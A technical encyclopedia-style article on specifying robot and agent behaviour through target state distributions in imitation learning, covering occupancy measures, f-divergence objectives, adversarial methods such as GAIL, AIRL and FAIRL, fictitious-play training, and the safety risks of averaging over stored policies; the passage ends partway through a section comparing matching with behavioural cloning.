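# Specifying behaviour by a state distribution in imitation learning, and its use for safe imitation

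## Policies, state distributions and imitation learning

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a real or simulated robot, learns a task from records of an expert doing it. It is closely related to reinforcement learning, where the agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Rewards are often hard to write, and *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) gives driving a car and tying a knot as examples. From about 2018, researchers began to study another way to specify what an agent should do, usually called state marginal matching. The designer gives a probability distribution for how often the agent should be in each situation, and a training procedure searches for behaviour that matches it as closely as possible.

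### States, policies and time shares

The standard model of such an agent is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward, and a probability P(s′|s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action. In imitation learning, the reward is missing or hidden from the learner.

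A policy π is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. It may be random, in which case π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states the agent visits and actions it takes. One run from start to finish is an episode, and every episode here lasts T steps.

Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, define the state marginal distribution of a policy as

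ρ_π(s) = E[(1/T) Σ_t 1(s_t = s)]

The term 1(s_t = s) equals 1 if the agent is in state s at step t and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts visits to s. Dividing by T turns the count into a share of the episode, and the expectation E averages that share over all episodes the policy might produce. The result is the probability that the agent is in s at a randomly chosen time step. Lee and colleagues describe it, slightly loosely, as the probability that the policy visits s.

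Take a cleaning robot that can be in a hall, on a staircase or at its charging dock. It always starts in the hall. From there its policy sends it to the dock or to the stairs with probability 1/2 each. From the stairs it goes back to the hall, and once at the dock it stays. With T = 3 only two trajectories are possible, and they are equally likely:

- hall, dock, dock
- hall, stairs, hall

The first trajectory spends 1/3 of its steps in the hall and 2/3 at the dock; the second spends 2/3 in the hall and 1/3 on the stairs. Averaging the two gives ρ_π(hall) = 1/2, ρ_π(dock) = 1/3 and ρ_π(stairs) = 1/6. (Half of all episodes include the stairs. The 1/6 is a share of time, not a share of episodes.)

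The state marginal ρ_π matters even when a reward is available, because the expected total of any function of the state over an episode of fixed length T equals T times the function's average under ρ_π (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019, *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*). If the robot gets 1 point for each step at the dock and −3 for each step on the stairs, the formula gives 3 × (1/3 − 3/6) = −0.5, which matches the average of the two trajectory totals, 2 and −3. So a reward that depends only on the state affects the ranking of policies only through ρ_π. State marginal matching skips the reward and specifies the desired ρ_π directly.

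This desired distribution is called the target distribution, p*(s). It is realisable if some policy can produce it exactly in the given environment. The robot's first step is always in the hall, so with T = 3 no policy can bring the hall's probability below 1/3, and a target of 10% for the hall is not realisable. Training can still aim for such a target and get as close as the environment allows.

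### Three distributions with overlapping names

The finite-episode marginal is only one way to summarise where a policy spends its time. A second uses a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 to give later steps less weight:

d_π(s) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The version over state-action pairs is called the occupancy measure. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) leave out the factor (1 − γ), so their measure sums to 1/(1 − γ) instead of 1. They also cite a result that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, which can be recovered by dividing the weight of each pair (s, a) by the total weight of state s. A distribution over states alone may not determine a unique policy.

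The third notion is the stationary distribution, the share of time spent in each state as the number of steps goes to infinity. Lee and colleagues note that ρ_π approaches it as T grows.

For the cleaning robot, with the same policy throughout, the three come out very differently:

| Distribution | Hall | Stairs | Dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite episode, T = 3 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | 0.168 | 0.076 | 0.756 |
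| Long run | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The robot eventually reaches the dock and stays there, so the long-run state distribution gives the stairs zero probability. The bottom row is therefore no help to someone who wants to keep the robot off the stairs.

Long-run distributions also tend to need extra assumptions. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) assumes a single recurrent class, meaning that all policies end up circulating among the same set of states. The robot's world violates this assumption, because a policy that always picks the stairs would go back and forth between the hall and the stairs forever.

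All three notions are in current use. Lee, Sun and Abbeel (2025), in *SEMDICE*, define the discounted and long-run versions together, where γ = 1 gives the long-run version, while Kulkarni (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, uses the long-run one. It is safer to check the formula than to rely on the name. For example, Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, a survey of imitation from state records, call the discounted measure "stationary". Below, ρ_π means the finite-episode marginal unless stated otherwise.

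### Learning from an expert

Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation. It needs only state-action pairs from the expert, without a reward or any interaction with the environment. It uses ordinary supervised learning to train the policy to give high probability to the expert's action in each recorded state. When the policy runs, a small mistake can take the agent to a state the expert never visited, where it has no examples to follow and makes further mistakes. The severity of this problem depends on the task. In Ho and Ermon's experiments, cloning never got above 60% of expert performance on a simulated humanoid, but on Reacher, a simple arm task, it needed fewer demonstrations than their own method did.

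Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the expert's trajectories, and reinforcement learning on that reward then yields a policy. In its usual modern form, it also requires the ability to run policies in the environment. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) builds on the maximum-entropy version, in which a trajectory becomes exponentially more likely as its total reward rises, and the algorithm looks for the reward that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. This assumes that the expert acts optimally, or nearly so. Many such algorithms are slow because they must repeat reinforcement learning each time they revise the reward. The problem is also ambiguous, because adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward, for any function Φ of the state, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Demonstrations from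 an optimal agent therefore cannot in general show which of these rewards is the true one.

Adversarial imitation avoids the slow inner loop. The best-known method is Ho and Ermon's, generative adversarial imitation learning or GAIL, which takes expert trajectories with their actions, plus access to the environment. It repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and collect its state-action pairs.
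2. Train a discriminator, a classifier that tells the expert's pairs from the agent's.
3. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for pairs that the discriminator takes for the expert's.

If this succeeds completely, the two occupancy measures coincide, so the discriminator cannot distinguish them and outputs 0.5 everywhere. Fu and colleagues point out that this makes it useless as a reward for training anything else.

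Their alternative, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), takes the same inputs but gives the discriminator the fixed form exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), where f = g + γh(s′) − h(s). The function g is the learned reward, and h is meant to absorb the ambiguity described above. They prove that g recovers the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic and both g and the true reward depend only on the state.

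Recorded actions are sometimes unavailable, or of little use because the expert's body differs from the learner's. Burnwal and colleagues review a large group of methods that learn from sequences of states without actions. State marginal matching also ignores the order of the states, and a designer can specify the target distribution by hand, without an expert.

### Measuring the distance between two distributions

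To bring ρ_π close to p*, a method needs a number for how far apart they are. Most methods here take it from the family of f-divergences. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and with the target as the first argument,

D_f(p* || ρ_π) = Σ_s ρ_π(s) f(p*(s) / ρ_π(s))

Three choices of f, which Ni and colleagues tabulate, cover nearly everything in this literature.

- f(u) = u log u gives the forward KL divergence, KL(p* || ρ_π) = Σ_s p*(s) log(p*(s) / ρ_π(s)).
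- f(u) = −log u gives the reverse KL divergence, KL(ρ_π || p*) = Σ_s ρ_π(s) log(ρ_π(s) / p*(s)).
- f(u) = u log u − (1 + u) log((1 + u)/2) gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence, KL(p* || m) + KL(ρ_π || m), where m is the average of the two distributions. Many textbooks put a factor of 1/2 in front; Ho and Ermon do not.

All three are zero when the distributions agree. Jensen-Shannon is symmetric in its two arguments and the KL divergences are not, as a case with two states shows. Let the target be (0.9, 0.1) and let the agent split its time evenly, (0.5, 0.5). With natural logarithms,

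forward KL = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

reverse KL = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511

The Jensen-Shannon divergence for the same pair is about 0.203. The two KLs differ because they weight the states differently. The agent spends five times as long in the second state as the target specifies. Reverse KL weights that mismatch by the agent's share of time there, 0.5, and forward KL by the target's share, 0.1. Forward KL therefore penalises the policy for missing states that are likely under the target, and reverse KL penalises it for visiting states that are unlikely under the target. When a policy cannot match the whole target, minimising forward KL tends to spread it over all the target's peaks, while minimising reverse KL tends to concentrate it on some of them.

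Ghasemipour and colleagues compared imitation methods in these terms. Behavioural cloning minimises a forward KL between the expert's and the learner's action choices, averaged over the expert's states, so its objective has no term for the states the learner reaches. Ho and Ermon derived that GAIL minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between occupancy measures. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates this result, but the survey by Burnwal and colleagues writes GAIL's objective as a reverse KL. AIRL's objective is more disputed. Ghasemipour and colleagues derive a reverse KL over state-action pairs, but Ni and colleagues reject that reading and class AIRL as an approximation, with biased weights, to a forward KL over whole trajectories.

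### Where the idea came from

The founding papers on state distributions began with different questions. In December 2018 Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, asked what an agent can usefully learn without a reward signal. Their main answer was to spread its visits as evenly as possible by maximising the entropy of its state distribution. They also wrote down the KL divergence to an arbitrary given distribution, in both directions, before Lee and colleagues named the matching objective in June 2019. Lee and colleagues were asking whether exploration could have an explicit objective that a single policy meets. In November 2019 Ghasemipour and colleagues asked why adversarial methods beat behavioural cloning when demonstrations are few. With four demonstrations on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, cloning scored −62, AIRL 8,043 and a forward-KL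 variant of AIRL 7,924. Since both versions of AIRL did well, they ruled out the direction of the KL as the main cause and credited the matching of state distributions. That seems plausible, but both versions also practised in the environment during training, which cloning never does, and the comparison with cloning cannot separate the two explanations. They then trained policies on hand-drawn state distributions, without an expert. In November 2020 Ni and colleagues asked whether an expert's state distribution is enough to learn a stationary reward, a fixed reward function that can be used to train a new policy from scratch.

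## Writing a preference as a target distribution

A designer can supply a target distribution either as a formula or as a set of points. The method of Lee and colleagues needs a formula, because it computes p*(s) for the states the agent visits. The method of Ghasemipour and colleagues needs only example states, which a short script can generate without moving a robot. A formula is convenient for a preference such as "close to this spot", but a shape with no simple formula is easier to specify with points.

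### Forms of target

To make an agent stay near a goal g, the designer can write a Gaussian centred on it:

p*(s) ∝ exp(−‖s − g‖² / 2σ²)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and σ sets how far from the goal the agent should spread. For several acceptable goals, the designer adds several Gaussians, each with a weight that sets its share of the agent's time. In one of Lee and colleagues' test environments, a point-like agent starts where m long hallways meet, and the target puts probability 1/m at the end of each hallway. This target is not realisable because the agent also has to spend time in the hallways. Separate peaks also make training harder, and Ghasemipour and colleagues warn that a policy may never discover some of them. Demonstrations avoid this problem because the expert reached every state in the recording.

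A designer who wants the agent to cover a range of states can make the target density uniform over that range. For D'Claw, a three-fingered robot hand that turns a handle, Lee and colleagues made the target distribution of the handle's angle uniform from −180° to 180°. They also gave lower density to states in which the joints moved fast or were far from their starting position.

An agent preparing for a search can sometimes do better than uniform coverage. Suppose it will later have to find a goal drawn from a known distribution p_g. If it spends a share p*(g) of its time steps at g, it needs on average at most 1/p*(g) episodes to get there. Lee and colleagues minimise the average of this bound over goals drawn from p_g. When the agent must hit the goal exactly, the best target is p* ∝ √p_g. With two goals of probability 0.9 and 0.1, the square roots are in the ratio 3:1, so the target is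 (0.75, 0.25). The bound then averages 0.9/0.75 + 0.1/0.25 = 1.6 episodes, compared with 2 for either a uniform target or one that copies p_g.

For a simulated point that moves in a plane, Ghasemipour and colleagues wrote a few lines of Python that place 16,000 target points along a spiral with two turns and a final radius of 16, plus a little noise. The script increases the angle and radius in even steps, so the points are roughly a dozen times as dense along the curve at the centre as at the outer end. A policy that matches them must therefore move proportionally more slowly near the centre. Someone who only wanted a spiral might not notice that the script also specifies this change in speed.

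The designer can define the target over only a few features of the state, such as the x-y position of a walking robot. This keeps the target short, but the target then does not constrain what the policy does with the other features.

### Scores instead of probabilities

Probabilities must sum to 1, and for a robot whose state has dozens of continuous dimensions the sum is usually impossible to compute. With reverse KL the designer does not need it. Let u(s) be any score that is higher for better states, and define p*(s) = exp(u(s))/Z, where Z is the unknown sum of exp(u) over all states. Then

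KL(ρ_π || p*) = Σ_s ρ_π(s) log ρ_π(s) − Σ_s ρ_π(s) u(s) + log Z

The policy has no influence on Z, so minimising this divergence is the same as maximising

E_ρ[u(s)] + H(ρ_π)

Here E_ρ[u(s)] is the average score over the agent's own states, and H(ρ_π) = −Σ_s ρ_π(s) log ρ_π(s) is the entropy of its state distribution. (In forward KL, Z does not affect the best policy either. But that average runs over the target's states, so the method needs samples from p*, which are hard to draw from a bare score.)

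Example points can also be turned into a score. *Energy-Based Imitation Learning* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2021) trains a neural network to output an energy E, with density p = exp(−E)/Z, so that E is low where the examples are dense. The method adds random noise to each example and trains the network so that a step down the slope of E moves the noisy point back towards the original. The policy then learns from a fixed reward, which is a linear rescaling of −E.

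Adding a constant to the score u does not change the target distribution, because Z absorbs it, but multiplying u by a constant does. Doubling u squares every ratio between densities, so a state that originally scored one point more than another goes from e ≈ 2.7 times as dense to about 7.4 times as dense. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, doubling all rewards does not change the best policy. Liu and colleagues state that their linear rescaling does not affect the optimum either, but their objective contains an entropy term, so this holds only if the weight of the entropy changes by the same factor.

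Lee and colleagues' target for Fetch, a simulated robot arm with a block on a table, gives a sense of the numbers. The score has three terms, with weight 20 for the block's being on the table, 1 for a gripper close to the block and 0.1 for small actions. A difference of 20 points makes a state with the block on the table e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as dense as the same state with the block on the floor. (The formula as printed has the sign the other way round, which would make a fallen block the preferred outcome. The accompanying text shows that they intended the opposite, so this is presumably a misprint.)

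In a variant of the task, they wanted the block to be on the left half of the table more often, so they raised the table term there by 0.1, which they call a slightly higher reward. If the weight of 20 still applied, this made the target density e² ≈ 7.4 times as high on the left half as on the right, which is more than a slight preference. They then measured how far the distribution of the block's horizontal position was from this target. The gap was half as large with their method as with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards randomness in the actions. A simple baseline that counts visits did equally well, and no method closed the gap completely.

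### Keeping the proportions

Since a high log p*(s) marks a good state, it may seem enough to use log p* as an ordinary reward. This produces a different behaviour. Suppose a cleaning robot can move freely among three rooms, and its target is 60% of the time in the living room, 30% in the kitchen and 10% in the corridor. A robot that follows these proportions collects on average

0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1 ≈ −0.90

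per step. One that never leaves the living room collects log 0.6 ≈ −0.51, which is better, so a learner that maximises log p* abandons the other two rooms. The entropy term reverses the ranking. The entropy of the 60/30/10 split is 0.90 and that of staying put is 0, so the totals are 0 and −0.51, and the matching policy wins.

Lee and colleagues describe the same effect through a pseudo-reward, log p*(s) − log ρ_π(s), which is positive in states that the agent visits too rarely and negative in states that it visits too often. As the robot spends more time in the living room, the reward for being there falls, until the shares match the target. Without the entropy term, −log ρ_π(s), the policy converges to the mode of the target, its most probable state. If the target is one narrow Gaussian, that may be what the designer wants, and matching the distribution would only make the agent hover around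 the goal. The entropy term is useful when the proportions themselves matter.

In the hallway task, SAC received the score as an ordinary reward and explored only one of three hallways. All the ends have the same score, so a reward maximiser gains no reward by leaving the first one it finds. State marginal matching explored all three. With three, five and seven hallways, state marginal matching reached the end of about 60% of them, while SAC rarely reached more than 20%.

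A later comparison is less tidy. Gu, Diaz and colleagues (2021), in *BRAXLINES*, a toolkit for training simulated robots within minutes, tested log p* alone against two rewards that take the agent's own distribution into account. For Ant, a four-legged robot, and for a humanoid, the target was a distribution with two peaks over the horizontal velocity. They scored the results by energy distance, which is twice the average distance between an agent's sample and a target sample, minus the average distances within each group. It is zero for a perfect match. The table gives the averages over 10 training runs, with lower values better:

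| Reward | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| log p* − log ρ_π (as in AIRL) | 1.45 ± 0.84 | 2.59 ± 1.19 | 1.12 ± 0.21 |
| log p* − log(p* + ρ_π) (as in GAIL) | 0.52 ± 0.64 | 0.80 ± 0.46 | 1.79 ± 0.41 |
| log p* alone | 2.61 ± 0.42 | 1.83 ± 0.57 | 2.04 ± 0.97 |

Using log p* alone as the reward came last on HalfCheetah and the humanoid, as the theory predicts. On Ant it beat the AIRL reward, even though optimising the AIRL reward exactly would match the target distribution perfectly. The results vary enough between runs that this could be chance. But a reward that changes with the policy is also harder to optimise than a fixed one, which in practice can cancel the advantage of the better objective.

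Not every method that takes a goal distribution as input matches it. Furuta, Matsuo and Gu (2021), in *Generalized Decision Transformer for Offline Hindsight Information Matching*, point out that DisCo RL, a 2021 method that trains one policy for many goal distributions, maximises log p* without the state entropy term. It therefore solves an ordinary reward problem.

### Experiments with hand-made targets

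Ghasemipour and colleagues trained policies on four kinds of scripted target, using the reverse-KL version of f-MAX, their adversarial training method. The point in the plane learned to trace an infinity sign and the spiral. In Pusher Draw, a simulated arm with seven joints learned to move its tip along a wave on the surface of an imaginary cylinder. Ghasemipour and colleagues showed these successes in plots and videos, but did not report a measured distance to the target.

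Pusher Push is harder because the same arm has to push an object to a goal. The target distribution covers five numbers: the three coordinates of the arm's tip and the two horizontal coordinates of the object. For each of 200 imaginary episodes, the script picks a starting place for the object and draws 50 points on the straight line from the arm to it. It then adds 50 points with the arm and the object together, close to the goal. The trained policy did push the object, but Ghasemipour and colleagues acknowledge that it fell far short of what ordinary reinforcement learning achieves with the task's own reward. They still find the result intriguing because only scripted lines and points guided the policy.

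One possible reason for the weak result is a gap in the target distribution. In the script, the object always starts more than 0.17 units from the goal, and the points at the goal have a standard deviation of only 0.02. This leaves a band with practically no points, which every successful push has to cross, so the target discourages part of the movement it should bring about. Ghasemipour and colleagues do not discuss this and did not test a target with the gap filled in, so it remains a guess. But the mistake is easy to make when a person draws the important stages of a task and leaves out the transitions.

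In the target distribution for Fetch Push, the block's positions were spread evenly over a rectangle on the table, excluding a disc in the middle where the block starts. The gripper's positions lay in a small ring around the block. The resulting policies pushed the block around the region and kept it from crossing the boundary. The only aim was to cover the region, so the target needed no intermediate stages.

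Liu and colleagues repeated the exercise for a point moving in a plane, using 4,000 hand-made samples. Their network recovered the shape of the drawing well, but the agent went back and forth near its starting point. A likely cause is that their objective keeps the entropy of the actions but not that of the states, so no term lowers the reward of a place where the agent has already spent enough time. The agent completed the path only after they added a bonus for exploring along the x-axis. They present the experiment as a way to avoid careful reward design, although adding this bonus was a form of it.

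All of these policies were trained in a simulator, but Furuta and colleagues tried to match a target using only recorded data. They started from the Decision Transformer, a sequence model that learns from recorded trajectories to predict the next action, given the total reward still to come. Their version, the Categorical Decision Transformer, replaces that reward with a histogram of some feature, such as the robot's velocity, over the rest of the trajectory. Each recording shows which actions produced its histogram, so supervised learning is enough. After training, the designer gives the model the histogram of the desired behaviour.

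The error is the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average distance probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For forward-velocity targets from held-out recordings of three simulated robots, the average error was 0.35, compared with 0.39 for the original Decision Transformer, which received only the feature's total, and 1.50 for behavioural cloning, which received no target. For robots that run at a steady pace, the total therefore provides most of the information about the target distribution.

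A two-peaked target separated the methods more clearly. The training data contained recordings of HalfCheetah running forward and recordings of it doing backflips. The target combined the two, so that HalfCheetah had to run first and then flip within one episode. The error was 1.63 for the histogram model and 2.70 for the Decision Transformer. But a cloning baseline that takes an example trajectory as input reached 1.66, so the histogram had no real advantage over an example. These two methods were also close, at 0.14 and 0.16, on running speeds left out of the training data. This approach avoids the search for distant peaks, but the designer can ask only for behaviour that the recordings more or less cover.

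### The design work that remains

Lee and colleagues argue that a target distribution is often easier to provide than demonstrations. A complete trajectory is hard to specify for a robot with many joints, while a target needs only some aggregate statistics about the desired behaviour and need not be realisable. Ghasemipour and colleagues offer hand-designed distributions as an easier substitute for expert recordings. Neither group timed people writing targets and giving demonstrations, so the claim rests on plausibility and the examples.

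One of Lee and colleagues' own tests showed a problem with writing target states by hand. To compare their method with GAIL, they had to generate 10,000 example states from their targets, in place of an expert's. They chose sensible positions for the block or the handle and filled most of the remaining dimensions with random values between −10 and 10. Many of the resulting states were out of the robot's reach, so the discriminator learned to recognise the examples almost perfectly and the policy could not fool it. Showing the discriminator only a few dimensions, such as the block's position, made it less able to tell the examples from the policy's states. A person who writes states by hand has to choose plausible combinations of joint angles and velocities or leave them out, whereas a recording of a real robot contains plausible combinations automatically.

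Leaving dimensions out means choosing features, and that choice can determine what the agent learns. Gu and colleagues say one limitation of their toolkit is that the user must supply a few features for which straight-line distance is a sensible measure of similarity. They show the effect of feature choice in a related kind of training, which rewards an agent for behaviours that a classifier can tell apart. The Ant robot learned only to hold slightly different poses when the classifier received its full state, but it learned to run in different directions when the classifier received only its two horizontal velocities.

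Specifying a target also doesn't automatically spare the designer from tuning a reward. In the Fetch experiments, Lee and colleagues gave every exploration method the same weighted sum, which their own method used as log p* and the others used as a reward. Either way, someone had to choose the weights 20, 1 and 0.1.

A target distribution has a clear advantage over a tuned penalty when the designer wants a specific proportion. Suppose the cleaning robot should spend 10% of its time in the corridor. With a fixed reward for each room, the best policy is to stay in the room with the highest reward, and if two rooms tie, every split between them is equally good. No penalty therefore makes 10% the only optimal share, whereas the designer can write 0.1 directly into a target distribution. However, many preferences do not specify a proportion, and some cannot be expressed as a state distribution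 at all.

People who find it hard to name proportions may still be able to say which of two situations they prefer. Lee and colleagues suggest learning p* from such comparisons, though their experiments use only hand-written targets. The usual models of human comparisons yield a score that is fixed only up to an added constant, which is enough for matching. But the scale of the score affects how the agent divides its time. If people choose A over B nine times out of ten, the scores in these models differ by log 9, and p* ∝ exp(score) would have the agent spend nine times as long in A as in B. People may reliably prefer A without wanting the agent to spend that much more time there, so someone would still have to decide how to convert the reliability of a preference into a proportion of time.

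## Training a policy to match a target distribution

The pseudo-reward for matching a target distribution p* is log p*(s) − log ρ_π(s). Because it includes the policy's own state distribution ρ_π, it changes whenever the policy does, unlike the fixed reward in ordinary reinforcement learning.

Freezing the reward, training the policy until it is optimal, and then recomputing the reward does not solve the problem. As Lee and colleagues point out, a fixed reward always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in a given state. Such a policy often cannot divide its time as the target requires. Suppose the cleaning robot, whose target is 60% living room, 30% kitchen and 10% corridor, picks one room per episode and stays there. If it always picks the living room, the pseudo-reward there is log 0.6 − log 1 ≈ −0.51, while in the two unvisited rooms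 it is unboundedly high. The next policy therefore goes to one of those rooms, for example the kitchen, and leaves the living room unvisited. The robot keeps changing rooms each time the reward is recomputed and never settles on a policy with the right proportions.

### A game between a policy and a density model

In a large environment ρ_π is also unknown, so Lee and colleagues estimate it with a density model q. For any q,

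E_ρ[log p*(s) − log q(s)] = E_ρ[log p*(s) − log ρ_π(s)] + KL(ρ_π || q)

The KL term is never negative, and it is zero when q equals ρ_π. Choosing q to make the left-hand side as small as possible therefore recovers the original objective, and matching becomes

max over π, min over q, of E_ρ[log p*(s) − log q(s)]

This is a zero-sum game in which one player chooses the policy and the other chooses the density model. The two problems are equivalent only if the model can represent the state distribution of every policy. With a less expressive model, some of the KL term remains and also rewards the policy for producing state distributions that the model fits badly.

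If each player simply responds to the other's latest choice, the game may go round in circles, as rock-paper-scissors does. Fictitious play, a method from 1951, has each player respond to the average of everything the opponent has done so far. Lee and colleagues cite classical results that this converges to an equilibrium, where neither player can improve alone. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

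1. Fit q to a buffer that holds the states from all earlier policies.
2. Keep q fixed and train the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward log p*(s) − log q(s).
3. Run the new policy and add its states to the buffer.

The output is the whole collection of policies. At the start of each episode the agent draws one of them at random, with equal probabilities, and follows it to the end. The state distribution averaged over the collection is what approaches the target, and the last policy alone need not be close to it. (In full fictitious play the policy also responds to an average of the past density models. In their experiments Lee and colleagues used only the latest model, which they had already fitted to the states of all the past policies.)

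With this change, the cleaning robot no longer switches between rooms without making progress. In each round it picks the room with the highest ratio p*/q, which is the room it has visited least relative to the target. Working through ten rounds by hand gives six policies for the living room, three for the kitchen and one for the corridor. Together they match the 60/30/10 target exactly, although each policy stays in a single room.

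Lee and colleagues showed the oscillation in a small grid with two crossing hallways, where they could compute the density model and the best policy exactly. Without averaging, the policy and the density model kept switching between the left and right halves of the grid, each in response to the other. Since there was no approximation error from neural networks, the oscillation must come from the game itself.

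The same grid had a "noisy TV" at the crossing, a state with adjustable randomness. State marginal matching with averaging visited the grid evenly at every noise level. Exploration methods that reward prediction errors visited the noisy state disproportionately often, and one of them covered the grid less evenly as the noise increased.

### What averaging means for safety

Averaging over policies can leave unsafe ones in use, a consequence that Lee and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose training produces 100 stored policies, and 10 of them cross an unsafe region every time they run. The agent draws a policy uniformly at random for each episode, so on average a tenth of episodes cross the region. Over 20 episodes, the chance of at least one crossing is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

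The averaged state distribution can make unsafe episodes look harmless. Suppose one episode in ten crosses an unsafe region, and each crossing takes 2 of the episode's 50 steps. The region's share of the average is then 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.4%, so a policy that behaves this way could perfectly match a target that allows 0.4% there.

Testing the collection as a whole is also unreliable. If only one of the 100 policies is unsafe, 100 test episodes, each using a randomly drawn policy, have a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of never running it. Testing each stored policy separately is better, and is feasible because there are finitely many. But deleting the policies that fail changes the state distribution. Without its corridor policy, the cleaning robot spends 67% of its time in the living room, 33% in the kitchen and none in the corridor.

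Merging the collection into one policy would not remove the problem either. The average of several occupancy measures is also an occupancy measure, so the division rule cited by Ho and Ermon gives a single policy with that average as its occupancy measure. This policy is in the unsafe region for the same discounted time as the collection was on average, though the time may be spread differently across episodes.

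In practice, for the simulated Fetch arm, Lee and colleagues used ten stored policies and drew recent ones exponentially more often, rather than drawing uniformly from all past policies. Uniform draws worked less well, possibly because the earliest policies had too little training. Too little training is also a reason to distrust those policies on safety. Five policies did about as well as ten, and a small set is easier to test, but the guarantee for the uniform average no longer applies.

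### How well it explores

Lee and colleagues trained each method on Fetch for one million steps, then divided the positions of the gripper and the block into bins and computed the entropy of the visits. State marginal matching covered the space at least as evenly as SAC, GAIL and three exploration methods. Lee and colleagues concede that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since their method maximises entropy. State marginal matching also took 44% more computing time per step than SAC.

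A second test on Fetch depends less on the objective. The measure was the number of episodes each trained policy needed to find a hidden goal position for the block on the table. State marginal matching had a success rate 20% higher than the next best method and reached that method's level in a quarter of the episodes. Without averaging, it did only about as well as its closest competitor, and adding averaging to the older exploration methods improved their coverage too. Much of the benefit on this task therefore seems to come from keeping several past policies rather than from the particular reward.

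Lee and colleagues also trained several policies at once, giving each an extra reward for visiting states from which a classifier could tell which policy was running. Going from one policy to two and then four sped up the search, but by less when they also averaged over past policies. They conclude that exploration may need only one of the two techniques.

Policies for the D'Claw robot hand were trained in simulation and run on the real hand, with five training runs per method and 100 test episodes per run. State marginal matching turned the handle further in both directions than the baselines. In one-sided tests against SAC, the p-values were 0.046 for the number of rotations, 0.019 for the largest clockwise angle and 0.001 for the largest counter-clockwise angle. A two-sided test would double these values, putting the number of rotations above the usual threshold of 0.05. State marginal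 matching also moved the handle through a wider range than SAC when trained directly on the hardware for 100,000 steps, about nine hours. These experiments tested coverage and did not address the harder problem of matching an uneven target.

### Matching from samples

f-MAX, the method with which Ghasemipour and colleagues trained on hand-drawn targets, learns from samples of the target. It works for most f-divergences and alternates between a discriminator step and a policy step.

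In the discriminator step, a neural network T(s) learns to maximise

E_{p*}[T(s)] − E_ρ[f*(T(s))]

Here f* is the convex conjugate of f, defined by f*(t) = max over u of (ut − f(u)). The best achievable value of this expression is the f-divergence, so the network estimates the divergence from samples alone. In the policy step, the network stays fixed and reinforcement learning trains the policy with f*(T(s)) as the reward.

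For reverse KL, f(u) = −log u, so the optimal network is T(s) = −ρ_π(s)/p*(s) and the reward is log p*(s) − log ρ_π(s) − 1. Apart from the constant, this is the pseudo-reward of Lee and colleagues.

An ordinary classifier gives the same information. If D(s) is its estimated probability that s came from the target, then with an optimal classifier

ℓ(s) = log D(s) − log(1 − D(s)) = log p*(s) − log ρ_π(s)

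Each divergence has its own reward as a function of ℓ. AIRL's reward, for reverse KL, is ℓ itself. GAIL's, for Jensen-Shannon, is log D. For forward KL, Ghasemipour and colleagues propose −ℓ·exp(ℓ) and call the method FAIRL. The table shows how much the rewards differ:

| Agent's density relative to the target's | Reverse KL (AIRL) | Jensen-Shannon (GAIL) | Forward KL (FAIRL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| one tenth | 2.30 | −0.10 | −23.03 |
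| equal | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 3 times | −1.10 | −1.39 | 0.37 |
| 100 times | −4.61 | −4.62 | 0.05 |

AIRL's reward corrects errors in both directions. GAIL's reward is always a penalty, and it almost disappears in states the agent visits too rarely. Strangely, FAIRL heavily penalises states the agent visits too rarely, and gives a small positive reward even in states the agent visits 100 times as often as it should. Ghasemipour and colleagues interpret this as covering the target from the outside inwards.

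The FAIRL reward has a problem that the FAIRL paper does not mention. The paper's derivation shows that the reward's average over the agent's states equals −KL(p* || ρ_π), provided the discriminator always keeps up with the policy, but the discriminator is frozen during the policy step. Suppose the target is an even split between states A and B, and the agent spends 60% of its time in A. The frozen FAIRL reward is 0.15 in A and −0.28 in B, so the policy step moves the agent further towards A. AIRL's reward is −0.18 in A and 0.22 in B, which corrects the imbalance. FAIRL's reward rises with the ratio of the agent's density to the target's until that ratio reaches about 2.7, then falls, so FAIRL can still bring a distant agent closer to the target but pushes in the wrong direction once the ratio is below 2.7.

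They introduced this reward because they believed that plain f-MAX fails for forward KL. Its reward in that case is the ratio p*(s)/ρ_π(s), which always averages 1 over the agent's states, so they concluded that it gives no signal. This conclusion also assumes that the ratio changes along with the policy. With a frozen discriminator, the ratio is 0.83 in A and 1.25 in B, so the reward correctly favours B.

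### Why matching beats cloning

Ghasemipour and colleagues designed FAIRL, a forward-KL version of AIRL, to test whether the direction of the KL divergence explains AIRL's advantage over behavioural cloning. If it does, FAIRL should do badly, as cloning does.

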